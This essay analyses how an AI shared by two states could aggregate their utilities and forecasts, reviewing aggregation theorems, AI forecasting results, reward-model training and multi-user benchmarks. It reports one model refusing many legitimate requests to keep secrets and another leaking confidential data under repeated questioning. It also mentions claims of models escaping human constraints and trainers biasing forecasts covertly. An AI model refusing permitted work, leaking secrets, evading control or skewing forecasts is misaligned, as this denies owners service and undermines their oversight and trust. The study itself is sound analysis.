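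Their simplest example can be adapted to a safety test. Upland thinks there is a one-third chance that an AI system is dangerous, and Lowland thinks the chance is two thirds. Both will see the results of an endless series of tests. Upland is 99 percent sure that the failure rate would be within half a percentage point of 70 percent for a dangerous system and of 30 percent for a safe one. Lowland is just as sure of 72 and 28 percent. Each thinks there is a 1 percent chance that the tests reveal nothing about danger, in which case any failure rate is equally likely.

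Suppose the system fails 70 percent of its tests in the long run. Upland expected this rate from a dangerous system, so it becomes almost certain that the system is dangerous. The rate fits neither of Lowland's figures, so Lowland concludes that the tests are worthless and keeps its probability of danger at two thirds.

| Long-run share of tests failed | Upland's final probability of danger | Lowland's final probability of danger | Change in the ratio of weights |
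|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | almost 100% | 67% | 3,300 to 1 toward Upland |
| 30% | almost 0 | 67% | 6,600 to 1 toward Upland |
| 72% | 33% | almost 100% | 6,600 to 1 toward Lowland |
| 28% | 33% | almost 0 | 3,300 to 1 toward Lowland |
| Any figure outside these narrow ranges | 33% | 67% | none |

The gap never falls below one third. At the start, each state expects that it will learn the truth and the other won't. Both will eventually predict the next test result equally well, so the weights will stop moving, but the AI will still have to use a different probability of danger for each state. Upland could also gain an enormous amount of weight merely because it put the failure rate at 70 percent instead of 72.

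People sometimes reject evidence for being too strong, so this may be less of a trick than it looks, even though both states ignore a result that nearly fits. Acemoglu and colleagues consider inspectors who look for nuclear residue. Residue at one site suggests a covert weapons program, and residue at three sites looks like proof, but if the inspectors find it everywhere in the country, they will start to suspect their instruments.

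How much this matters depends on how probable the parties consider large surprises. Under some conditions, disagreement lasts if their doubts about the evidence have a thick tail, so that large surprises are not extremely improbable, and disappears if the tail is as thin as a normal distribution's. If the doubts are small enough, the parties' beliefs provably come very close together for a long time before they drift apart again. States could therefore sign a treaty while they really agree about the facts and find years later that their beliefs have diverged again.

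### What countries believe about AI

The effects of AI are an obvious subject for lasting disagreement, but differences in how people feel about AI don't show that they expect different things to happen. *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, an Ipsos survey of 32 countries, found that people in Asia and Latin America were more excited about AI, and people in Europe and North America more nervous. Someone's nervousness depends both on how likely they think a bad outcome is and on how much they would mind it. Two publics could make identical forecasts of job losses and still feel differently about AI because one cares more about growth. For a shared AI, that would be a difference in utilities, which fixed weights can handle.

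A Chinese essay published in November 2026 in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, comes closer to a statement of belief. It warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of Carnegie called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. On this question, official opinion in China may be closer to Western fears than the public mood in Asia would suggest. But the essay can't be scored as a forecast. An AI with shifting weights would need probabilities for things it will observe, and governments rarely publish those.

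Scored forecasts are the clearest evidence about beliefs because they leave values out. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares predictions of AI progress with what happened over the following 18 months, though it groups forecasters by type rather than by country. Superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitical events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. If two states had shared an AI over those months and taken their forecasts from different groups, the AI would probably have shifted weight from the state that listened to superforecasters to the one that listened to company leaders.

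Success at technical forecasting can be a poor guide to who should be believed on other subjects. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, finds that the technical predictions in Daniel Kokotajlo's essay *What 2026 Looks Like* held up, while its political, geopolitical and cultural ones mostly didn't. Under shifting weights, a state that did well on technical questions would lose weight for bad political forecasts only when the AI observed something relevant to them.

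### When the AI forecasts better than its owners

An AI with shifting weights uses Lowland's beliefs when it plans for Lowland, even if the software running the dam could forecast much better. The states could avoid much of the trouble by asking for that forecast before they sign and agreeing to believe it.

Suppose the AI gives a wet year a 55 percent chance, and both states accept this. The priority clause for wet and dry years, which was worth 8 to each state under its own forecast, is now worth 6.4 to Upland and 5.6 to Lowland, less than the 7 that each gets from equal sharing. Their separate dams, from which each had expected 7.25, are now worth 5.85 to Upland and 5.15 to Lowland. Both would therefore agree to equal sharing. A shared forecast can lead to this agreement when a pooled forecast could not, because the states believe the shared forecast when they compare the deal with their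 alternatives.

AI forecasts are now good enough to make this a serious option. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* rated several systems as level with superforecasters. The top system, from Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions from prediction platforms, which often concern novel, one-off events. On August 20, a bot led the Summer Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and machines, with 661 points to the best human's 621 (de Neufville 2026, *Tetlock Among the Machines*). AFP later reported that AI systems had taken the top two places.

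A separate Metaculus comparison tested ten professional forecasters against a team of the ten best bots. Ben Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the professionals led by only 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie, compared with 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. A team of all 274 bots did worse than the team of ten, trailing the professionals by 12 points per question. States that want to combine several forecasters should therefore choose them by their records rather than include every forecaster available.

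A state could also adopt the AI's forecasts unilaterally. If they are better than its own, it will lose less weight, and its partner will have a reason to adopt them too. Critch and Russell's theorem allows this, because a state's prior can include the belief that the AI forecasts well, and the AI's published forecasts can be among the observations. But if the states adopt the forecasts only after the AI has been running for some years, the weights stop changing at that point, and the state that was behind would have to negotiate to regain the weight it had lost.

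A good record on contest questions may not persuade a government about the questions that matter most. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, says that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions, such as who will win an election. Researchers don't yet know how well AIs do on conditional ones, such as how the result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. An AI choosing between policies depends on conditional forecasts. It has to predict what will happen if it releases the water and what will happen if it doesn't. Since it will do only one of these, nobody can directly check the other prediction.

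Some questions, such as how many people will live in the valley in a century, can't be answered until it is too late to use the answer. Others concern the AI itself, such as whether it is safe. Lowland would be unwise to rely on the AI's own answer to that, especially if Upland's engineers had trained it. Whoever controls the training could bias the forecasts toward the policies they prefer, and a small bias on untestable questions would be very hard to detect. The states can reduce this risk by using several forecasters from different builders, but agreement among them would prove little if they had all been trained on the same data.

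The states will probably accept the AI's forecasts for rain, river levels and everything else the gauges record, and the weights will then stay fixed. But they may keep their own beliefs about whether the system is dangerous or what the valley will need in a hundred years, and the treaty would have to specify whether the AI should pool those beliefs.

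## Do states and present AI systems fit the assumptions?

In the dam example, Upland has one set of wishes and one forecast, and the AI maximizes whatever formula the treaty contains. Real governments are groups of people who disagree, and engineers can't simply enter two weights into a language model. The theorems may still be useful if they hold under somewhat looser assumptions.

### A government is a group

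Majority votes can cycle within one government, as they can among several states. Suppose three equal factions in Upland's cabinet must decide whether to run the water in a side valley through turbines, keep it as a lake or sell it to Lowland. From best to worst, the energy faction ranks the options turbines, lake, sale; the parks faction ranks them lake, sale, turbines; and the treasury faction ranks them sale, turbines, lake. Majorities then prefer turbines to the lake, the lake to the sale, and the sale to turbines.

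No utility function can represent such a cycle. If the cabinet votes on two options and then votes between the winner and the third, the third always wins. The utility function that Upland gives the AI's engineers may therefore reflect little more than the order of the votes.

If the factions agree on the facts, they can solve this by applying Harsanyi's theorem to themselves. They give each faction a weight and submit the weighted sum as Upland's utility. If their forecasts differ, they face the same impossibility as the two states.

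The treaty could instead list the factions as separate principals and divide Upland's weight among them. Suppose Upland and Lowland start with equal weights. Half of Upland's weight belongs to a faction that puts the chance of a wet year at 75 percent, and half to a faction that puts it at 25 percent, as Lowland does. With shifting weights, Upland would have 365 times Lowland's weight after eight wet years out of ten, compared with 729 times if all of Upland had put the chance at 75 percent. After eight dry years out of ten, Upland would have about half of Lowland's weight, instead of 1/729 of it.

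Upland's internal division thus insures it against a bad forecast. But after the wet years, one faction has almost all of Upland's weight. So the AI has shifted power within Upland's government as well as between the two states, and few governments would sign a treaty that allowed this.

### When a state can't rank everything

The factions could also agree that Upland prefers one option to another only when all three factions do. Unanimous preferences can't form a cycle, but they leave many pairs of options unranked, including every pair in the side valley case.

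Danan, Gajdos and Tallon (2015), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences*, worked out how much of Harsanyi's theorem survives when parties can't rank every pair of prospects. They give each party a set of utility functions instead of one. A party considers one prospect at least as good as another only if every function in its set agrees. The joint agent also has a set, and everyone still agrees on the odds. Under the usual Pareto condition and a technical assumption, each of the joint agent's utility functions is a weighted sum of one function from each party's set. They note that this also helps when parties have complete preferences but outsiders know only part of them, as is likely in a negotiation between states.

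Suppose one Upland ministry values a month's stored water at 1 and another values it at 3, on a scale where a new road is worth 2. Upland then can't rank the water against the road. Lowland values the same water in its fields at 2. An AI that weights Upland and Lowland equally releases the water if it uses the first ministry's figure and holds it if it uses the second's. The theorem permits either figure, or any figure in between, so whoever chooses the figure decides who gets the water.

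The theorem even allows a joint agent to give one of a state's utility functions a weight of one quarter and another a weight of three quarters, in which case nobody could say what that state's weight was.

This freedom lets the joint agent ignore a view that every party considers plausible. Kurata and Nakamura (2026), in *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, limit this freedom by barring the joint agent from making any judgment that no party will make. They had already applied this condition to imprecise beliefs. They assume that all the parties' utility functions rank at least one pair of outcomes the same way. The condition then holds exactly when, for every combination of utility functions, one from each party, some weighted sum of them is among the joint agent's utility functions.

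Kurata and Nakamura had found that this condition usually left only one party with any weight when beliefs were imprecise, but it can give weight to everyone when the parties agree on the odds. It would require the dam's AI to keep both ministries' figures, though, so with equal weights the AI could not judge holding the water to be at least as good as releasing it, or the reverse. The gates must be open or closed, so the treaty would also need a default, such as leaving them as they are.

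### Ranges instead of exact odds

When states can give only ranges of probabilities, a joint agent that respects everything they all confidently agree on must use only probabilities that fall within every state's range. *Robust Social Decisions* (Danan, Gajdos and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a European climate policy. The French government puts the chance of 4°C of warming under the policy between 10 and 50 percent, and the British government puts it between 40 and 60 percent, so the European Commission may use only probabilities between 40 and 50 percent.

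If the French range ended at 30 percent, the ranges would not overlap, and the Commission could respect all such agreements only by giving one government no weight. It could instead respect only agreements about policies whose possible outcomes both governments value in the same way, which would let it use any probability from 10 to 60 percent. This weaker rule works whether or not the ranges overlap, but it gives less guidance.

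Under the stricter rule, a government has a reason to sound more certain than it is. If France gives a range of 10 to 50 percent and Britain says exactly 45, the Commission must use 45 or give Britain no weight. Shifting weights discourage this bluff because a state that names an inaccurate figure loses influence.

But an AI with shifting weights needs exact probabilities, not ranges. Suppose Upland says only that the chance of a wet year is between 60 and 80 percent, and Lowland says it is 25 percent. If they start with equal weights, then after eight wet years out of ten, Upland's weight is between 313 and 782 times Lowland's. After five wet years and five dry ones, it is between 0.45 and 3.4 times Lowland's, so the AI can't tell which state has more weight. The states would have to write one figure from the range into the treaty, such as 70 percent, even if nobody in Upland believed it.

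### Almost respecting unanimity

A real AI will sometimes make a choice that both owners consider wrong. Harsanyi's theorem does not cover such an AI, because it assumes that the joint agent always follows its owners' unanimous preferences. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (Nascimento, 2026) proved that small violations of this assumption change the theorem's conclusion only slightly.

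Suppose the AI's utilities run from 0 to 100, and whenever both states consider one prospect at least as good as another, the AI's utility for the first is at most 2 points lower than for the second. Then some weighted sum of the states' utilities, plus a constant, comes within 1 point of the AI's utility for every prospect. This is because, with the best weights, the difference between the AI's utility and the weighted sum varies by at most 2 points across prospects, so adding a suitable constant to the sum keeps the difference between −1 and 1.

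In common settings, such as lotteries over a finite list of outcomes, the distance from the AI's utility function to the nearest weighted sum is exactly half of the worst lapse. Inspectors who found that lapse would therefore know how far the AI was from the form Harsanyi's theorem requires. They would not learn whether the AI was fair, since one that ignored Lowland could still match a weighted sum perfectly, with a weight of zero on Lowland.

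Nascimento also shows that the conflict between unanimity and pooled beliefs is mild when the parties want nearly the same things. If two allies' utilities never differ by more than 1 point, an AI can use one ally's utilities with a weighted average of their forecasts. Its valuations will be within 1 point of the weighted sum of each ally's expected utility under its own forecasts. This result helps close allies but not Upland and Lowland, which want different things from the same water.

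### Changing one's mind without new evidence

In the interview with Filan, Critch said a "major shortcoming" of his framework is that it leaves out how people and computers change their beliefs merely by thinking. The framework's principals learn only from observations, and no physical agent can fully match this model because doing so would take infinite computation.

For example, Upland's hydrologists might run old rainfall records through a better model and lower their forecast from 75 to 60 percent. The AI has observed nothing new, so its formula does not account for the change.

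Thinking can also change what a state wants. Critch's example is the philosopher John Rawls's veil of ignorance, a thought experiment in which people choose principles of justice without knowing who they will be. Someone who tries it may change their view of fairness without learning any new facts. An AI bound to the utility function that a state signed years ago would keep acting on the old view. A treaty could allow revisions, but it would have to keep the scale of the utilities fixed, or a state could inflate them by claiming that its values had changed.

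### What preference training adds up

These results all concern the owners. As for the AI, developers do not usually build today's language models by writing down a weighted objective.

In a common method described in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025), the model instead produces two answers and a person picks the better one. A second system, the *reward model*, learns to predict such choices. The developers then train the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that this typically reduces preferences to a single reward. The people who made the choices may have disagreed, but a single reward doesn't record that.

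A standard reward model gives each answer a score *r* and predicts that people will choose answer A over answer B with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

If people compare every pair of answers equally often, the best-fitting scores make each answer's predicted number of wins equal its actual number. An answer with a higher score has more predicted wins, so the scores rank the answers by how many comparisons they won. This is the *Borda count*, a voting method in which each voter gives an option one point for every rival ranked below it. Siththaranjan and colleagues drew attention to this link between preference training and the Borda count.

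The Borda winner need not maximize any weighted sum of utilities. Suppose equal numbers of people from Upland and Lowland compare four plans for the river.

| Plan | Upland's utility | Lowland's utility | Comparisons won, for one judge from each state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the water | 10 | 0 | 3 |
| Release the water | 0 | 10 | 3 |
| Split it through a leaky canal | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Split it the same way, but late | 3 | 3 | 2 |

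The leaky canal gets the highest score, but its weighted sum is only 4 for any weights that add up to 1, while at least one of holding and releasing always has a weighted sum of 5 or more. The canal isn't Pareto-optimal, because a fair coin toss between holding and releasing would give both states 5. It wins only because the list includes the late version, which it beats with both judges. Without the late version, the other three plans tie.

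Win counts also don't measure how much people care. Suppose 80 percent of the judges gain 1 from holding the water and 20 percent gain 10 from releasing it. Releasing is worth two and a half times as much in total, but holding wins 80 percent of the comparisons. The problem can remain even if the judges choose with some randomness, and more reliably the more they care. If each judge follows the formula above, with utilities in place of scores, holding still wins about 58 percent of the time, because judges can't choose an answer more than 100 percent of the time, however strongly they feel. Social choice theorists call the worst such loss of total utility under a voting method its *distortion*.

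Another problem is that the method forces judges to choose even between answers they can't compare. Benavoli and colleagues proved that a judge in this position will look irrational to the AI, since she may choose differently when she sees the same pair again. A reward model may also treat her indecision as indifference. If Upland were indifferent between the stored water and the road, a slightly better road would make it prefer the road. But one ministry values the water at 1 and another at 3, so they still disagree when the road's value rises from 2 to 2.1.

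### Language models with several users

States could avoid this problem by giving a trained model explicit instructions about whom to serve and in what order. Yang and colleagues tested how well 26 language models follow such instructions. They formulate the model's task as maximizing a weighted sum of the users' utilities, as in Harsanyi's theorem, with weights set by someone outside the model. The model must also obey rules about authority and access to information.

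The benchmark has three tasks, all set in an invented workplace:

- Users with different ranks give conflicting instructions, such as a chief executive who stops a project and an engineer who wants to continue it. The model must choose which instructions to accept and then carry them out.
- The model guards confidential records. It must answer authorized users and refuse everyone else, including people who falsely claim to have permission.
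- The model schedules a meeting by asking each participant when they are free.

The table shows five of the models, with all scores out of 100. The score for choosing instructions falls when a model accepts a wrong instruction or rejects a right one.

| Model | Chooses the right instructions | Carries them out | Keeps secrets | Helps authorized users | Schedules the meeting | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
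| GLM-5.3 | 89.0 | 92.2 | 98.1 | 92.9 | 80.1 | 90.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9 | 93.1 | 91.1 | 84.1 | 69.4 | 87.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.3 | 93.4 | 98.6 | 73.9 | 64.8 | 85.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9 | 89.3 | 99.9 | 60.4 | 68.5 | 83.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 14.8 | 29.8 | 82.2 | 59.2 | 23.0 | 41.8 |

The newer models do far better than the old Llama, but their remaining failures would matter to states. GPT-5.6 Sol almost never leaked a secret, partly because it refused many legitimate requests. Claude Sonnet 5's privacy score fell from 99.7 in the first round of conversation to 91.1 in the tenth, so a partner that kept asking might eventually learn something confidential. Disagreement between users also made the models less reliable. GPT-5.6 Sol carried out instructions correctly 94.2 percent of the time when users agreed and 86.8 percent when they didn't. GLM-5.3 was the best at scheduling, but it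 still failed one time in five and did worse when participants revealed only some of their constraints at first.

The interfaces Yang and colleagues used had no separate channels for different users, so they had to put everyone's messages into a single user's turn and label each with its sender's name. Two states sharing an AI should not rely on such labels to tell their orders apart. Yang and colleagues recommend checking permissions outside the model, which seems essential for a shared AI.

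The benchmark tests whether models follow assigned priorities, not whether they can weigh competing interests. In the task with conflicting instructions, the higher authority wins however little it has at stake. With ordinary weights, a large enough loss to a junior user could outweigh a small gain to the chief executive. Yang and colleagues leave more general aggregation to future work.

The four policies from the geometric proof could test whether a model weighs the two states correctly. A model that does should choose Balance when A's weight is 0.60 and Favor A when it is 0.65. A model that always favors the state with the larger weight would choose Favor A both times.

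### Weights that nobody chose

A language model may also favor some countries without being told to. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for such hidden values in 23 language models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes and repeatedly asked each model which of two it would prefer. They presented each pair in both orders, in case a model tended to pick the first option.

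They then fitted a utility to each outcome. In their method an outcome's utility is a bell curve, with a mean μ and a spread σ, and the model picks *x* over *y* with probability

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means differ by 1 and the square root is also 1, the model picks *x* about 84 percent of the time.

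The larger models had surprisingly consistent preferences. In the largest, fewer than 1 percent of sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle. A large language model can therefore satisfy utility theory's assumption of transitive preferences better than Upland's cabinet does.

Mazeika and colleagues also used the fitted utilities to calculate exchange rates between lives in different countries, such as how many American lives a model treats as equal to one Japanese life. They found that models implicitly value lives differently by country. If a model's fitted utility for saving a life, with no change set at zero, were 3 in Upland and 1.5 in Lowland, the model would in effect give Upland's people twice as much weight. That weight would not have come from a treaty, and the states might not know about it.

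These weights are less definite than the ones in a treaty. Harsanyi's utilities come from choices between gambles, but these weights come from how reliably a model picks one outcome over another. They also depend on what the model is doing when someone asks it to choose.

Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, repeated the experiment with 50 outcomes and five models. They asked the question on its own, as Mazeika and colleagues had, and also embedded it in four writing tasks: a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay and a video script.

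The broad ordering of outcomes hardly changed, with an average rank correlation of 0.96 between settings. But 61 percent of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two settings, and the rankings of lives saved in seven world regions were among the least stable. For the median pair of outcomes, the exchange rate differed between settings by a factor of 2.47. The rate between money and human lives varied less, by a factor of about 1.9.

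In the earlier river example, changing the ratio of the two states' weights from 1 to 2.47 would raise the favored state's share of the water from half to 86 percent.

Trhlik and colleagues also had the models compare 15 countries on matters such as beauty, culture and democracy. In one model, changing the setting significantly altered 37 percent of the comparisons they tested, while rewording the question altered 10 percent and changing the randomness of the answers altered 5 percent. All five models leaned more toward the Global South when writing video scripts and more toward the Global North when answering the question on its own.

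This is a serious criticism of the claim that each model has one fixed set of national weights. The weights may still be harmful, since a model that favors different countries in different settings may be harder to inspect than one with a constant bias. We also can't tell from the study whether the setting changes a model's preferences or only its prediction of what the user wants to hear.

A state can't assume that a model shares its values just because a domestic company built it. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) compared models' answers on moral questions with those of Chinese and American participants and found the models closer to the Americans overall, with American values persisting in the Chinese-made models. It also wouldn't be safe to let a model work out what each state wants. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) tested how well nine open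 models could reproduce the values of people in 59 countries, and their average accuracy ranged from 54 to 74 percent. The model with the highest average accuracy was markedly more accurate for some countries than for others, so it would have misrepresented some owners more than others.

States might be able to train the agreed values into a model. Mazeika and colleagues adjusted one model's utilities to match the values of a citizen assembly, which reduced its political bias and carried over to new situations. Given the results of Trhlik and colleagues, inspectors would want to check whether the trained values hold in every kind of task the AI performs.

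A safer design would use the language model only to predict what each policy would do to the river. A separate, much simpler program would then apply the states' own utilities and the treaty's weights. The states could inspect that program line by line, although the model's predictions might still be biased toward Upland.
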